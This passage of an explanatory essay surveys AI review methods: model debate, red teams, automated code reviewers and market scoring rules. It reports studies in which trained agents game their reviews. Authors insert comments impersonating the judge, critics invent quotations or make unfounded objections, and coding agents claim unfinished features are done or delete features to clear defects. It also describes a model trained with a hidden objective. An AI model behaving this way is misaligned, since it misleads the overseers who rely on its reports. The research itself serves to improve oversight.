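| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
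| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate, including the first two mathematics rows. But on mathematics, the comparison with consultancy makes debate look more helpful than it was. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate did not improve its accuracy and consultancy lowered it. For the larger Qwen pair, debate's gain on mathematics is 15.5 points over consultancy but 4.9 over the answer alone. In the first three rows of the table, debate beat both baselines by at least 14 points.

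In all three mathematics rows, hearing the author agent defend its answer lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points. When Elasky and colleagues read transcripts, they found that consultancy produced much more false agreement than the other formats. An author's defence can therefore make a judge perform worse even when the author sincerely believes the answer. This is relevant to reviewer drift, though it isn't drift in the strict sense because the judges had not first given a verdict and then retreated from it.

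Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, raised two objections in the comments on the post. One was that macro-F1 favours balanced verdicts and consultancy pushes judges toward approval, so debate could score higher without helping the judge tell right from wrong. Elasky and colleagues replied that on the larger Qwen pair's programming questions, random judges with the same approval rates would differ by only about one point, whereas the actual gap was 14. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful rows, by 7.6 to 10.9 points on code and puzzles but only 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics.

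His other objection was that a critic that may agree with the author agent is not an adversary, so the system is closer to a well-organized grader than to debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it. The researchers agree. This may not matter to someone building a review system, because a critic that is free to approve also has less reason to invent faults. But the results can't show whether a judge would cope with a critic that was trying to win.

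### What the critic and the judge must each contribute

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. The three successful pairings met both conditions, and the other two met neither.

The first condition has good support. The critic's lead over the judge predicted whether a pairing succeeded. Being better at checking answers than at producing them did not predict success on its own, because every debater model had that ability, including those in the pairings that failed. The critic's lead was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair, so those judges had almost nothing to gain from the critic. In the successful pairings, the judge's score with the critic's help came within three points of the critic's own.

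For the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the successful pairings did so in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarized what the critic had said.

The June rewrite weakens this second condition. It compares the judges' recall, the share of relevant cases they identify, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, recall on the programming questions fell from 0.875 to 0.466 when the critic was wrong, although this judge had appeared to check its verdicts in 98% of the debate transcripts reviewed. Some of the fall must come from the questions, since those the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues now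 think the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution for themselves.

If so, the judge added little, and an operator could have used the critic's verdict directly. This works as long as the critic is honest. These critics were not rewarded for misleading anyone, and they erred mostly by approving wrong answers.

The rewrite also says that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold, which varies by subject. This threshold is hard to use for prediction because the researchers inferred it from the same few pairings it is meant to explain. The gpt-oss judge could solve 59% of the programming questions alone and gained nothing from debate on them, while Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles and gained the most from debate compared with seeing only the answer. The gpt-oss pair also counts as a failure on code and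 a success on mathematics. A developer would do better to give the critic and the judge separate sets of work with known faults and see whether the critic finds more of them.

In every pairing, the critic and judge came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. A critic from a different family might be more or less helpful.

### A company's report of a large gain

Scale AI, which sells training data, reports that debate between models raised the share of wrong answers caught in expert-level problems from 23% to 82%. Two models solved each problem separately, then debated if they disagreed with each other or with the proposed answer, and a third model gave the verdict. The 23% baseline came from a single call to one of the debating models with its largest allowed thinking budget.

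The baseline never used the judge. In the tests with proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 debated, and OpenAI's o3 judged. Since Scale did not report how o3 performed alone, a better judge could account for some of the improvement. But the largest gain in those tests was 35 points, so the 59-point gain must come from the tests with open models. The judge there was an 8-billion-parameter model, smaller than either debater, so a stronger judge is unlikely to explain that gain. It more likely came from having two independent attempts at the problem. Scale did not test whether the debaters' separate answers would have caught as many errors without the debate. The advantage of peer discussion often disappeared in that comparison.

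The system also flagged correct answers as wrong more often, by 29 percentage points on average. Half the answers in Scale's test sets were wrong, but its final reviewers had been flagging only 9% of real items. If 90 of 1,000 items were wrong and the same rates applied, the system would catch about 53 more errors and wrongly flag about 264 more correct items. That may suit a company that cares most about keeping errors out of its product, but it would mean a lot of extra work for a team that has to investigate each flag.

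### Judges who already hold a view

Hidden stories and new programming problems are useful because judges start without opinions about them. Carro and colleagues studied judges who already had opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

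People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% under debate. Under consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so some of its gain might have come from confused readers guessing the second time, but guessing would not have taken them to 57.6%. The researchers also asked some people about a related statement that the debate had not covered, and 58.4% chose correctly, which was not significantly better than chance.

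AI judges given no artificial beliefs started with much higher accuracy, and debate did not consistently help them.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, ended up with accuracy close to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the facts were already in the larger models' training data, so a debate between one true and one false statement added little information and could confuse them. This fits the hidden-text experiments, in which debate supplied facts that the judge had no other way to get.

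The researchers also instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. Claude judges with true beliefs became slightly more accurate and those with false beliefs slightly less, possibly because they gave more weight to arguments for their own side. The instructions told judges both to keep their assigned perspective and to revise it if given strong reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

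Using several judges helped people more than it helped models. When Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not raise accuracy further. Panels of three Claude judges that had to reach consensus did worse. Their accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. Discussion can therefore make a panel less accurate even if the debate did no harm.

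In an earlier study, Rahman and colleagues recruited people with strong views about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, to judge factual claims with the help of GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy by five points but lowered the mainstream group's by more than seven, so debate had a clear advantage over consultancy only for the mainstream group.

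Consultancy did badly because consultants were persuasive even when they were wrong. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept it in only 49.3% of sessions. People also became more confident after consultancy in many cases where they were wrong. Debate reduced both problems, probably because a second expert disputed the false claim.

The two studies agree about people but seem to disagree about AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges human profiles, with ages, political leanings and COVID-19 beliefs, and these judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But the debaters in that study had source documents to cite, and those in the study by Carro and colleagues did not. The comparisons also differed. Rahman and colleagues report that AI judges did better after debate than after consultancy, whereas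 Carro and colleagues also measured how the judges answered before hearing anyone. A judge can be more accurate after debate than after consultancy, yet no more accurate than it was before hearing anyone, as happened with the gpt-oss judge on mathematics.

### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, which introduces a problem that these experiments avoid. A model rewarded by a judge will gradually find whatever the judge wrongly rewards, which is called reward hacking. A judge that is accurate at the start of training may be badly wrong after the model has made thousands of attempts to earn rewards.

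In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the author agent wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted it. In the debate version, a critic running on the same model wrote a short critique before the judge voted, and its reward was the share of votes that rejected the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

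In the baseline, the author agent's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The agent learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, such comments did not become common, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed stable for much longer.

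Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The difference at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by counting several attempts at one question as independent. It matters more that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak, because when nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks and may train well past that point.

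The benefit also seemed to require training the critic alongside the author agent, since a fixed critic did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs. Two simpler remedies also failed. The author agent exploited the judge faster when the judge compared pairs of solutions, and asking for numbered steps lowered accuracy.

### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic under the same pressure can exploit the judge too. In the first runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers restored the balance by penalizing critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. A drawback of the word limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

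One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only flaws that changed the answer. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved like a critic that had been told to attack. Training overrode the instructions because the critic's reward was always higher when the author lost.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), critics learned to exploit the judge with harsh, unfounded objections. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language as incomplete or inadequate. When it had two turns, it learned to agree at first and then denounce the solution in its last message, when the author agent could no longer reply. The judge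 rejected more and more correct solutions. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but more slowly. Wells and colleagues mainly blame the debate rules, which always rewarded the critic for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, gave it no incentive to be honest, and let it speak last.

Even so, the author agent's solutions became more accurate during training, and with the weak judge they ended up more accurate than under consultancy. This is possible because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The author agent is still rewarded three times as often for a correct solution as for a wrong one, but an operator who used that judge to review work would reject 70% of the correct solutions. Debate can therefore improve the author agent while making the judge's verdicts less accurate, and a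 critic trained through debate may not make a good reviewer.

Wells and colleagues describe these results as early signs. Each method was trained only once, and the team put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the starting model had nearly mastered the problems, leaving the critic few real faults to find. That would encourage false objections, just as ordering a reviewer to object to sound work does.

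In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to study these pressures with fewer resources. They sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with a judge. This selection imitates training, since both favour whatever the judge rewards. The problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check each step.

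Selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered their accuracy on the programming problems. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference, so a fixed critic seemed to be enough. This appears to contradict Kenton and colleagues, whose fixed critics failed. However, the selection was mild compared with a full training run, and the author agent may not have had enough chances to find the fixed critic's weaknesses. Gould and colleagues could also have missed a modest benefit from selecting critiques, because they used only 28 problems.

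### When a rebuttal is worth having

A rebuttal lets the author agent answer the critic before the judge decides. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals had almost no effect. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without a rebuttal in 94% to 99% of cases. The critique already included an assessment of whether the answer was right, and the judge mostly adopted it. A single critique therefore gave nearly all the benefit with fewer model calls.

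Training changes what the critic says, and Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weakened judge that could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the author agent's solution and to claim falsely that the author had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. When the author could reply, the judge went back to checking the mathematics. Its verdicts stayed more accurate, and the author's accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge had achieved without rebuttals. Rebuttals did not help the normal judge, because it already judged well enough without them.

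With the rebuttal added, the judge also saw a response from the author agent, which could recognize an invented quotation and had an incentive to point it out. The critic did not become more honest, as its opening critiques were much the same as before, and the author agent replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. At test time, an untrained critic invents few quotations, so a rebuttal has little to correct.

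The order of speaking also matters. Kenton and colleagues gave the author agent the last word. In the longer debates run by Wells and colleagues, the critic spoke last and used its final turn for an attack that nobody had a turn left to answer. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, or penalizing a critic when the author agent shows that an objection is spurious. They had not yet tested either change.

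Rebuttals can also reduce accuracy. In the experiments by Gould and colleagues, they made the selected solutions more accurate on programming and puzzles but less accurate on Lean proofs, where giving the author agent more time to think worked better than debate. A rebuttal is also a defence by the author, and such defences misled the mathematics judges in consultancy. Before adding rebuttals, a developer could show the judge sound work with a false critique and faulty work with a true one, each with and without the author's reply. The reply is worth including if it increases the judge's acceptance of sound work more than its acceptance of faulty work.

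## Red teams: reviewers rewarded for finding faults

A red team succeeds when it finds a fault, whereas a critic in a debate succeeds when the judge believes its objection, whether or not the objection is true. Unlike an ordinary reviewer, a red team tries to break the work that the author agent is trying to finish. It also differs in how it is scored and whom it reports to. The operator scores it on the faults it finds, so it loses nothing if the task takes another round. It reports to someone who can hold the work back, rather than to the author agent.

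A red team can produce evidence that anyone can check, while a devil's advocate only has to argue a case and a debater has to persuade a judge. Suppose a payment program charges a customer twice if the connection drops at the wrong moment. A red team can write a test that drops the connection at that moment and records two charges. Anyone can rerun the test, and a confident reply from the author agent won't change the result.

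### Military and security origins

The term "red team" comes from the United States in the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the military in which red represented the Soviet Union. In computer security, a red team tries to break into an organization's network with the organization's permission, then reports how it got in. A blue team defends the network. The two sometimes work together as a purple team, which lets the defenders learn from each attack, but the closer contact can lead to complacency and groupthink.

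The Defense Science Board advises the US Department of Defense. Its report *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) examines how the department had used red teams. It defines them broadly as groups that an organization sets up to challenge its own plans, which includes devil's advocates. The board's chairman called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best".

A red team can fail through capture, when it loses its independence to the organization it is supposed to challenge. The Defense Science Board adds that a team can give up its own independence by trying to work out what its sponsor really wants, which resembles sycophancy in a language model. A team can also fail if it has too little contact with the people whose work it tests or with those who make the decisions, because they then dismiss it as just another outside critic.

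The board's best example of a lasting red team is a Navy program that has looked for weaknesses in American ballistic missile submarines since the early 1970s. The team had access to the details of the submarine program and was free to criticize it. It answered to a senior official who was outside the submarine program's management and could order corrections.

Other teams found real weaknesses but had little clear effect. In one missile defense program, groups of about six young officers and engineers, with no access to classified information about the system, designed countermeasures to it and often built them. Several worked in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether this work had much influence on the program. In the 2002 exercise Millennium Challenge, the opposing force was supposed to have some freedom to act as it chose, but according to the board, the organizers orchestrated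 events in a way that prevented this.

These are the judgements of experienced people, and the board did not compare similar projects with and without red teams. But its advice is easy to apply to AI agents. A designer can give the red team the code, specification and logs, and let the author agent reply only after the system has recorded the finding. This lets the red team learn the work in detail before hearing the author agent's assurances. The operator can also prevent the author agent from closing a finding itself.

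The board also warns against treating the exercise as a contest, because it should improve the challenged team's product. A reviewer that earns points only for finding faults has no reason to help repair them. The Air Force's red team considered its work successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase.

### How the reward shapes the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer thinks a change to a program has a 20% chance of being faulty. The table shows the reviewer's average score for approving or objecting under four reward rules, assuming the operator can always tell a real fault from a false one.

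| What the operator pays for | Approve | Object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for finishing the task | 1 | 0 |
| 1 point for any objection | 0 | 1 |
| 1 point for a confirmed fault | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 point for a confirmed fault, minus half a point for a false one | 0 | −0.2 |

Paying for completion favours approval, and paying for each objection favours false alarms. Paying only for confirmed faults doesn't stop false alarms either, because a wrong guess costs nothing. If each false objection costs k points, the reviewer should object only when the chance of a fault is above

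k / (1 + k).

At k = 0.5, the reviewer should object when a fault is more than one-third likely. A larger penalty produces fewer false alarms but leaves more real faults unreported. As in debate, these rewards and penalties affect a language model only if developers use them in training or to choose between models and prompts.

Rewarding reviewers by the number of faults they find also affects which faults they look for. Unless the operator weights faults by severity, ten misspelled error messages earn ten points and a security hole earns one. Faults that are hard to reproduce, such as bugs that depend on exact timing, may not be worth the effort of finding.

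Rewarding reviewers for finding faults also causes a problem when the work is sound, because a careful search that finds nothing gets the same reward as no search. An operator can check how well the red team is searching by planting known faults. If the team finds 16 of 20 planted faults and 8 real ones, it is catching about 80%, so the code probably had about ten real faults and two remain. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which Mahmud's circuit experiment gives reason to doubt.

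### False alarms and the value of a test

Most of a critic's flags can be wrong even if the critic is fairly accurate. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are faulty, and the critic flags 80% of the faulty changes and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 8 faulty changes and 18 sound ones, so only 8 of its 26 flags are right.

Now suppose the critic must also supply a test that reproduces each fault, and that 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones pass this check. On average, 7.2 real flags and 0.9 false ones remain, so about 89% of the remaining flags are right. The check also removes some real flags, so the share of faulty changes the system catches falls from 80% to 72%.

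| | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Test passes 5% of false flags | 7.2 | 0.9 | 89% |
| Test passes 50% of false flags | 7.2 | 9 | 44% |
| Test passes 5% of false flags, but only 1 change in 100 is faulty | 0.72 | 0.99 | 42% |

The third row shows what can happen if the critic writes the test from the same mistaken reading that produced the flag. In the earlier exam-marks example, a test with an empty list crashes the averaging function every time, but the specification rules out empty lists. The test proves how the program behaves, but someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is wrong. The expected result should therefore come from the specification, an existing program known to be right, or a person. The last row shows that even a good test leaves many false alarms when faults are rare.

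Tests can also pass when the code is faulty. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes coding agents that declared features complete when they had written only a placeholder or part of the code. Some of the agents' own tests checked that a program accepted a command-line option but not that the option did anything. Although a failing test can establish a fault, passing tests don't show that untested behaviour works. The study concludes that confidence in large programs has to rest on evidence independent of the agent that wrote them, such as the original project's tests and realistic workloads.

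The operator needs to check repairs as well as reported faults, because a reviewer can remove a fault by undoing the feature that contains it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and had Claude models review the changes and fix the defects. Most of the defects broke project rules, such as which part of a program may depend on which. Working alone, the largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, removed every planted defect in 100 of 125 runs (80%), but in 44 of those 100 it did so by removing a newly added file or otherwise undoing the feature. Only 56 runs (45%) ended with the defects repaired and the feature working.

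When an external checker told the same model where each defect was and what the repair should achieve, the share of working repairs rose to 93%. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do with ordinary tools. Still, it illustrates why a red team's finding should come with a test that the feature still works, since the author agent can otherwise satisfy the red team by deleting the feature.

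Wynter also gave the agents five changes with no planted defect. Agents working alone usually edited the code anyway, but they left it unchanged when the external checker reported nothing to fix. Five changes are too few to estimate a rate, and some of the edits may have been harmless, but telling agents to review and fix code does seem to make them find something to fix.

### Early critics and an auditing exercise

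In 2022, before these agents existed, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them. The researchers also found signs that the models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques, so a critic that reports no flaws may still have detected some.

Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than the company's paid human reviewers, but it also invented some. When people worked with the critic and confirmed its findings, they caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

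In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could audit a model itself rather than its output. They trained a language model with a hidden objective, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, which the researchers could confirm because they had planted it. The fourth team could only send the model messages, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. One team is too few to prove that access made the difference, but the result fits the Navy's experience with its submarines.

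### What automated code reviewers catch

Recent tests of code reviewers use faults that people have already found and fixed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each to the change that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found later. Each agent reviewed the original change without being told it contained a bug, and ranked its comments by severity.

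The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that the original reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The original reviewers and the agent together would therefore have caught 82.1% of the whole set. The agent running Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7%.

Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on two private codebases at a large company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project. In the main test, agents also did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix an earlier bug. Yang and colleagues suggest that checking whether the fix worked distracted agents from new faults. In some transcripts, agents trusted misleading code comments or descriptions of the change. An author agent's account of its work can therefore mislead a reviewer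 before the two exchange any messages.

This test did not count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and the researchers checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. A prompt that encouraged more thorough exploration raised detection by up to 5.8%, but the test can't show how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured both how many defects AI reviewers found and how many of their comments were useful. It used 174 known defects from Python projects, and judge models rated whether each comment identified the defect, made another valid suggestion, or did neither. The best agents found about a third of the defects. When they criticized and revised their own reviews, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 found nearly the same share (33.7% and 33.0%), but GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage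 points lower. An operator who counted only the defects found would therefore have chosen GPT-5-mini, which was cheaper but much noisier.

A reviewer can score well on usefulness while missing important faults, because sound style advice also counts as useful. Judge models rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The ratings are also subjective. The three judge models disagreed about how many comments were useful, and on a sample of 60 comments, one of them matched the majority of three human experts 71.7% of the time.

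The gap between one-third and 71.9% is at least partly due to which models were tested. Pereira and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5, and the defects they used had all escaped the original review. GPT-5-mini, which was in both experiments, caught 33.7% of the defects in theirs and 33.4% of the escaped bugs in the test by Yang and colleagues. Neither experiment let an author agent argue back, so both measure what a reviewer finds on first reading and can't show whether it would later drift toward consensus.

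Asking for more faults doesn't always add noise. In the first version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), pressing an agent to find more bugs increased the noise, but in the later version self-criticism improved both detection and usefulness for all four models. Some of the difference may come from the models or how the researchers judged comments.

False alarms were much more common in *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which compares a new review tool with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With two of the models, Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the known issues, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one. The new tool found fewer issues (12% to 20%), but 25% to 38% of its comments matched. Its designers credit a filter that removes a comment only if the code change directly contradicts it, which keeps objections about code elsewhere. They were testing their own tool, and some of the unmatched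 comments may describe real faults that nobody had listed. Still, a filter like this is an easy alternative when a full reproduction test isn't possible.

### Running the work instead of reading about it

Reviewers of research papers can similarly either read a description of the work or examine the work itself. Times Higher Education, a magazine about universities, reports on an experiment in which 936 AI agents did research for 12 weeks. More than 40 co-authors, from institutions including MIT and Stanford, studied the results. People chose broad themes, and each agent usually led one study, from reading earlier work to publication. The agents exchanged 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms, where they shared programs and criticized one another's work.

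In blind comparisons with recent papers by people, the agents' papers scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty. Agents often corrected their own mistaken claims in public, but the researchers concluded that interaction alone did not ensure rigour. When reviewers judged only the text of a paper, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the code behind the experiments. In the final week, one laboratory founded its own journal, where running the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

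This is good evidence that execution can expose faults that discussion leaves in place. It is weaker evidence of how much execution helps in general, because it comes from one week at one journal. The agents also weren't strictly red teams, since they published their own research as well as criticizing other agents' papers.

Some of the benefit comes from access to the code, even if nobody runs it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), papers by three AI research agents all received lower scores when reviewers could compare them with the code and logs. Some papers described components that were missing from the code, or settings that differed from those used. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, gives an example from human research of an error that reviewers could not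 have found from the paper alone. The paper reported 1,000 random iterations of a test, but an AI reviewer read the code and found that it performed only 68 fixed ones, one for each region of the brain.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports similar catches in data-analysis projects, including data loaded in reverse order and an analysis that ran on simulated instead of real data. Human reviewers had not raised these problems.

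*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) measures how much access to the full record of the research helps an automated auditor. It corrupts claims in research reports and gives the same auditor the same reports twice, once with the record and once without it. Because the researchers know which claims they corrupted, they can score the auditor without relying on anyone's opinion. A third condition, in which the auditor could also run the code, would show how much running it helps beyond reading the record.

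Agents don't necessarily run code when they can. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, they spent most of their turns reading and searching. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Rewarding reviewers only for reproduced faults would give them a reason to run code more often.

Executing code also does little to expose errors of judgement, because a program can run perfectly even when it addresses the wrong question. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught problems with code, data and technique, but missed problems of interpretation and context.

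### Reviews that seem good and reviews that are right

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared AI reviews with human ones in 2026. According to Times Higher Education, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers that scholars had submitted to their own paid review service, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

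King and Worthington had expected to find a good case for human reviewing. King says that AI removes the "sycophancy" of a process in which authors, editors and reviewers all try not to offend one another. Their result suggests that AI reviews can be thorough and well written by editors' standards, although ten pairs is a small sample and a model judging reviews may favour another model's writing.

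But they measured how good the reviews seemed, not whether the reported faults were real. A review that lists six plausible weaknesses may look better than one that lists two, even if four of the six are mistaken, and a busy editor will rarely rerun the analysis to check. If developers reward critics for reviews that look good, the critics may simply write more, as the ones Kenton and colleagues trained did.

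*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a trial in which 522 human reviewers read work containing nine major errors and found 2.6 of them on average. That is a low standard, and AI reviewers may well exceed it. To test this, King and Worthington could plant errors in some papers and leave others unchanged. They could then count how many planted errors human and AI reviewers each find, and how many of their other criticisms a specialist with the data can confirm.

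## Prediction markets and scored forecasts

A red team paid only for reproducible faults has no reason to report a suspicion, but a prediction market can reward suspicions too. Traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a stated event happens, so a share's price works as a probability. A trader profits by moving the price toward the eventual outcome, loses money by moving it away, and earns nothing by agreeing with the current price.

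### Scoring one forecaster

A scoring rule scores a forecaster based on its stated probability and the outcome. Some obvious rules reward exaggeration. If the score equals the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome, a reviewer who believes that code has an 80% chance of passing its tests expects to score 0.68 for saying 80% and 0.80 for saying 100%.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect to earn the most by stating exactly what they believe. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. It pays b × ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and b sets the size of the stakes.

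An operator with several forecasters also has to combine their answers. An ordinary market does this through its price, but when there are few traders, they often can't find anyone to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson solved both problems in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) with a market scoring rule. Each trader may replace the current forecast with a new one, and earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's.

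### Hanson's rule and a worked trade

In practice, a program called a market maker sells shares in each outcome at any time. If it has sold qᵢ shares in outcome i, its cost function is

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)).

A trader pays the amount by which its purchase raises C. The price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of exp(qⱼ/b) over all outcomes j. Moving the price costs more when b is larger.

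Take the claim "this code passes the hidden tests", where neither the author agent nor the reviewers can see the tests. With b = 100 and no shares sold, the price is 0.5. A reviewer who believes the chance is 0.8 buys 138.6 shares for 91.6, which raises the price to 0.8. If the code passes, the shares pay 138.6 and the reviewer gains 47.0. If it fails, the reviewer loses 91.6. The reviewer's expected gain is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or 19.3.

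The table shows what the same reviewer expects if it moves the price to other levels.

| Price after the trade | Profit if the code passes | Profit if it fails | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no trade) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 18.2 | −22.3 | 10.1 |
| 0.8 | 47.0 | −91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.95 | 64.2 | −230.3 | 5.3 |

A reviewer who agrees with the price of 0.5 expects nothing from staying out and a loss from any trade.

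Another reviewer then finds what looks like a bug and puts the chance of passing at 0.3. It expects to gain 58.3 by moving the price from 0.8 to 0.3, but would have expected only 8.2 if the price had still been 0.5. A reviewer with good contrary evidence can therefore earn more by challenging a price near 0 or 1 than one near 0.5.

If the code fails, the dissenter gains 125.3 and the earlier buyer loses 91.6, so the operator pays the difference of about 33.6. The operator's loss depends only on the starting and final prices, and can't exceed b × ln 2, or 69.3, however many reviewers trade. A group's forecasts therefore need not cost more than one person's, as Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*.

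Prices can also prevent informational cascades. In the earlier example, where each private impression was right 70% of the time, two favourable impressions would move the price from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.84. A third reviewer with an unfavourable impression would still think the work was probably sound, but it would expect to gain 6.6 by moving the price back to 0.7. The fourth reviewer could then infer that impression from the price change, whereas an "approve" would have hidden it. This assumes that the earlier impressions were independent and that the reviewers know how reliable they were.

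### What a market needs

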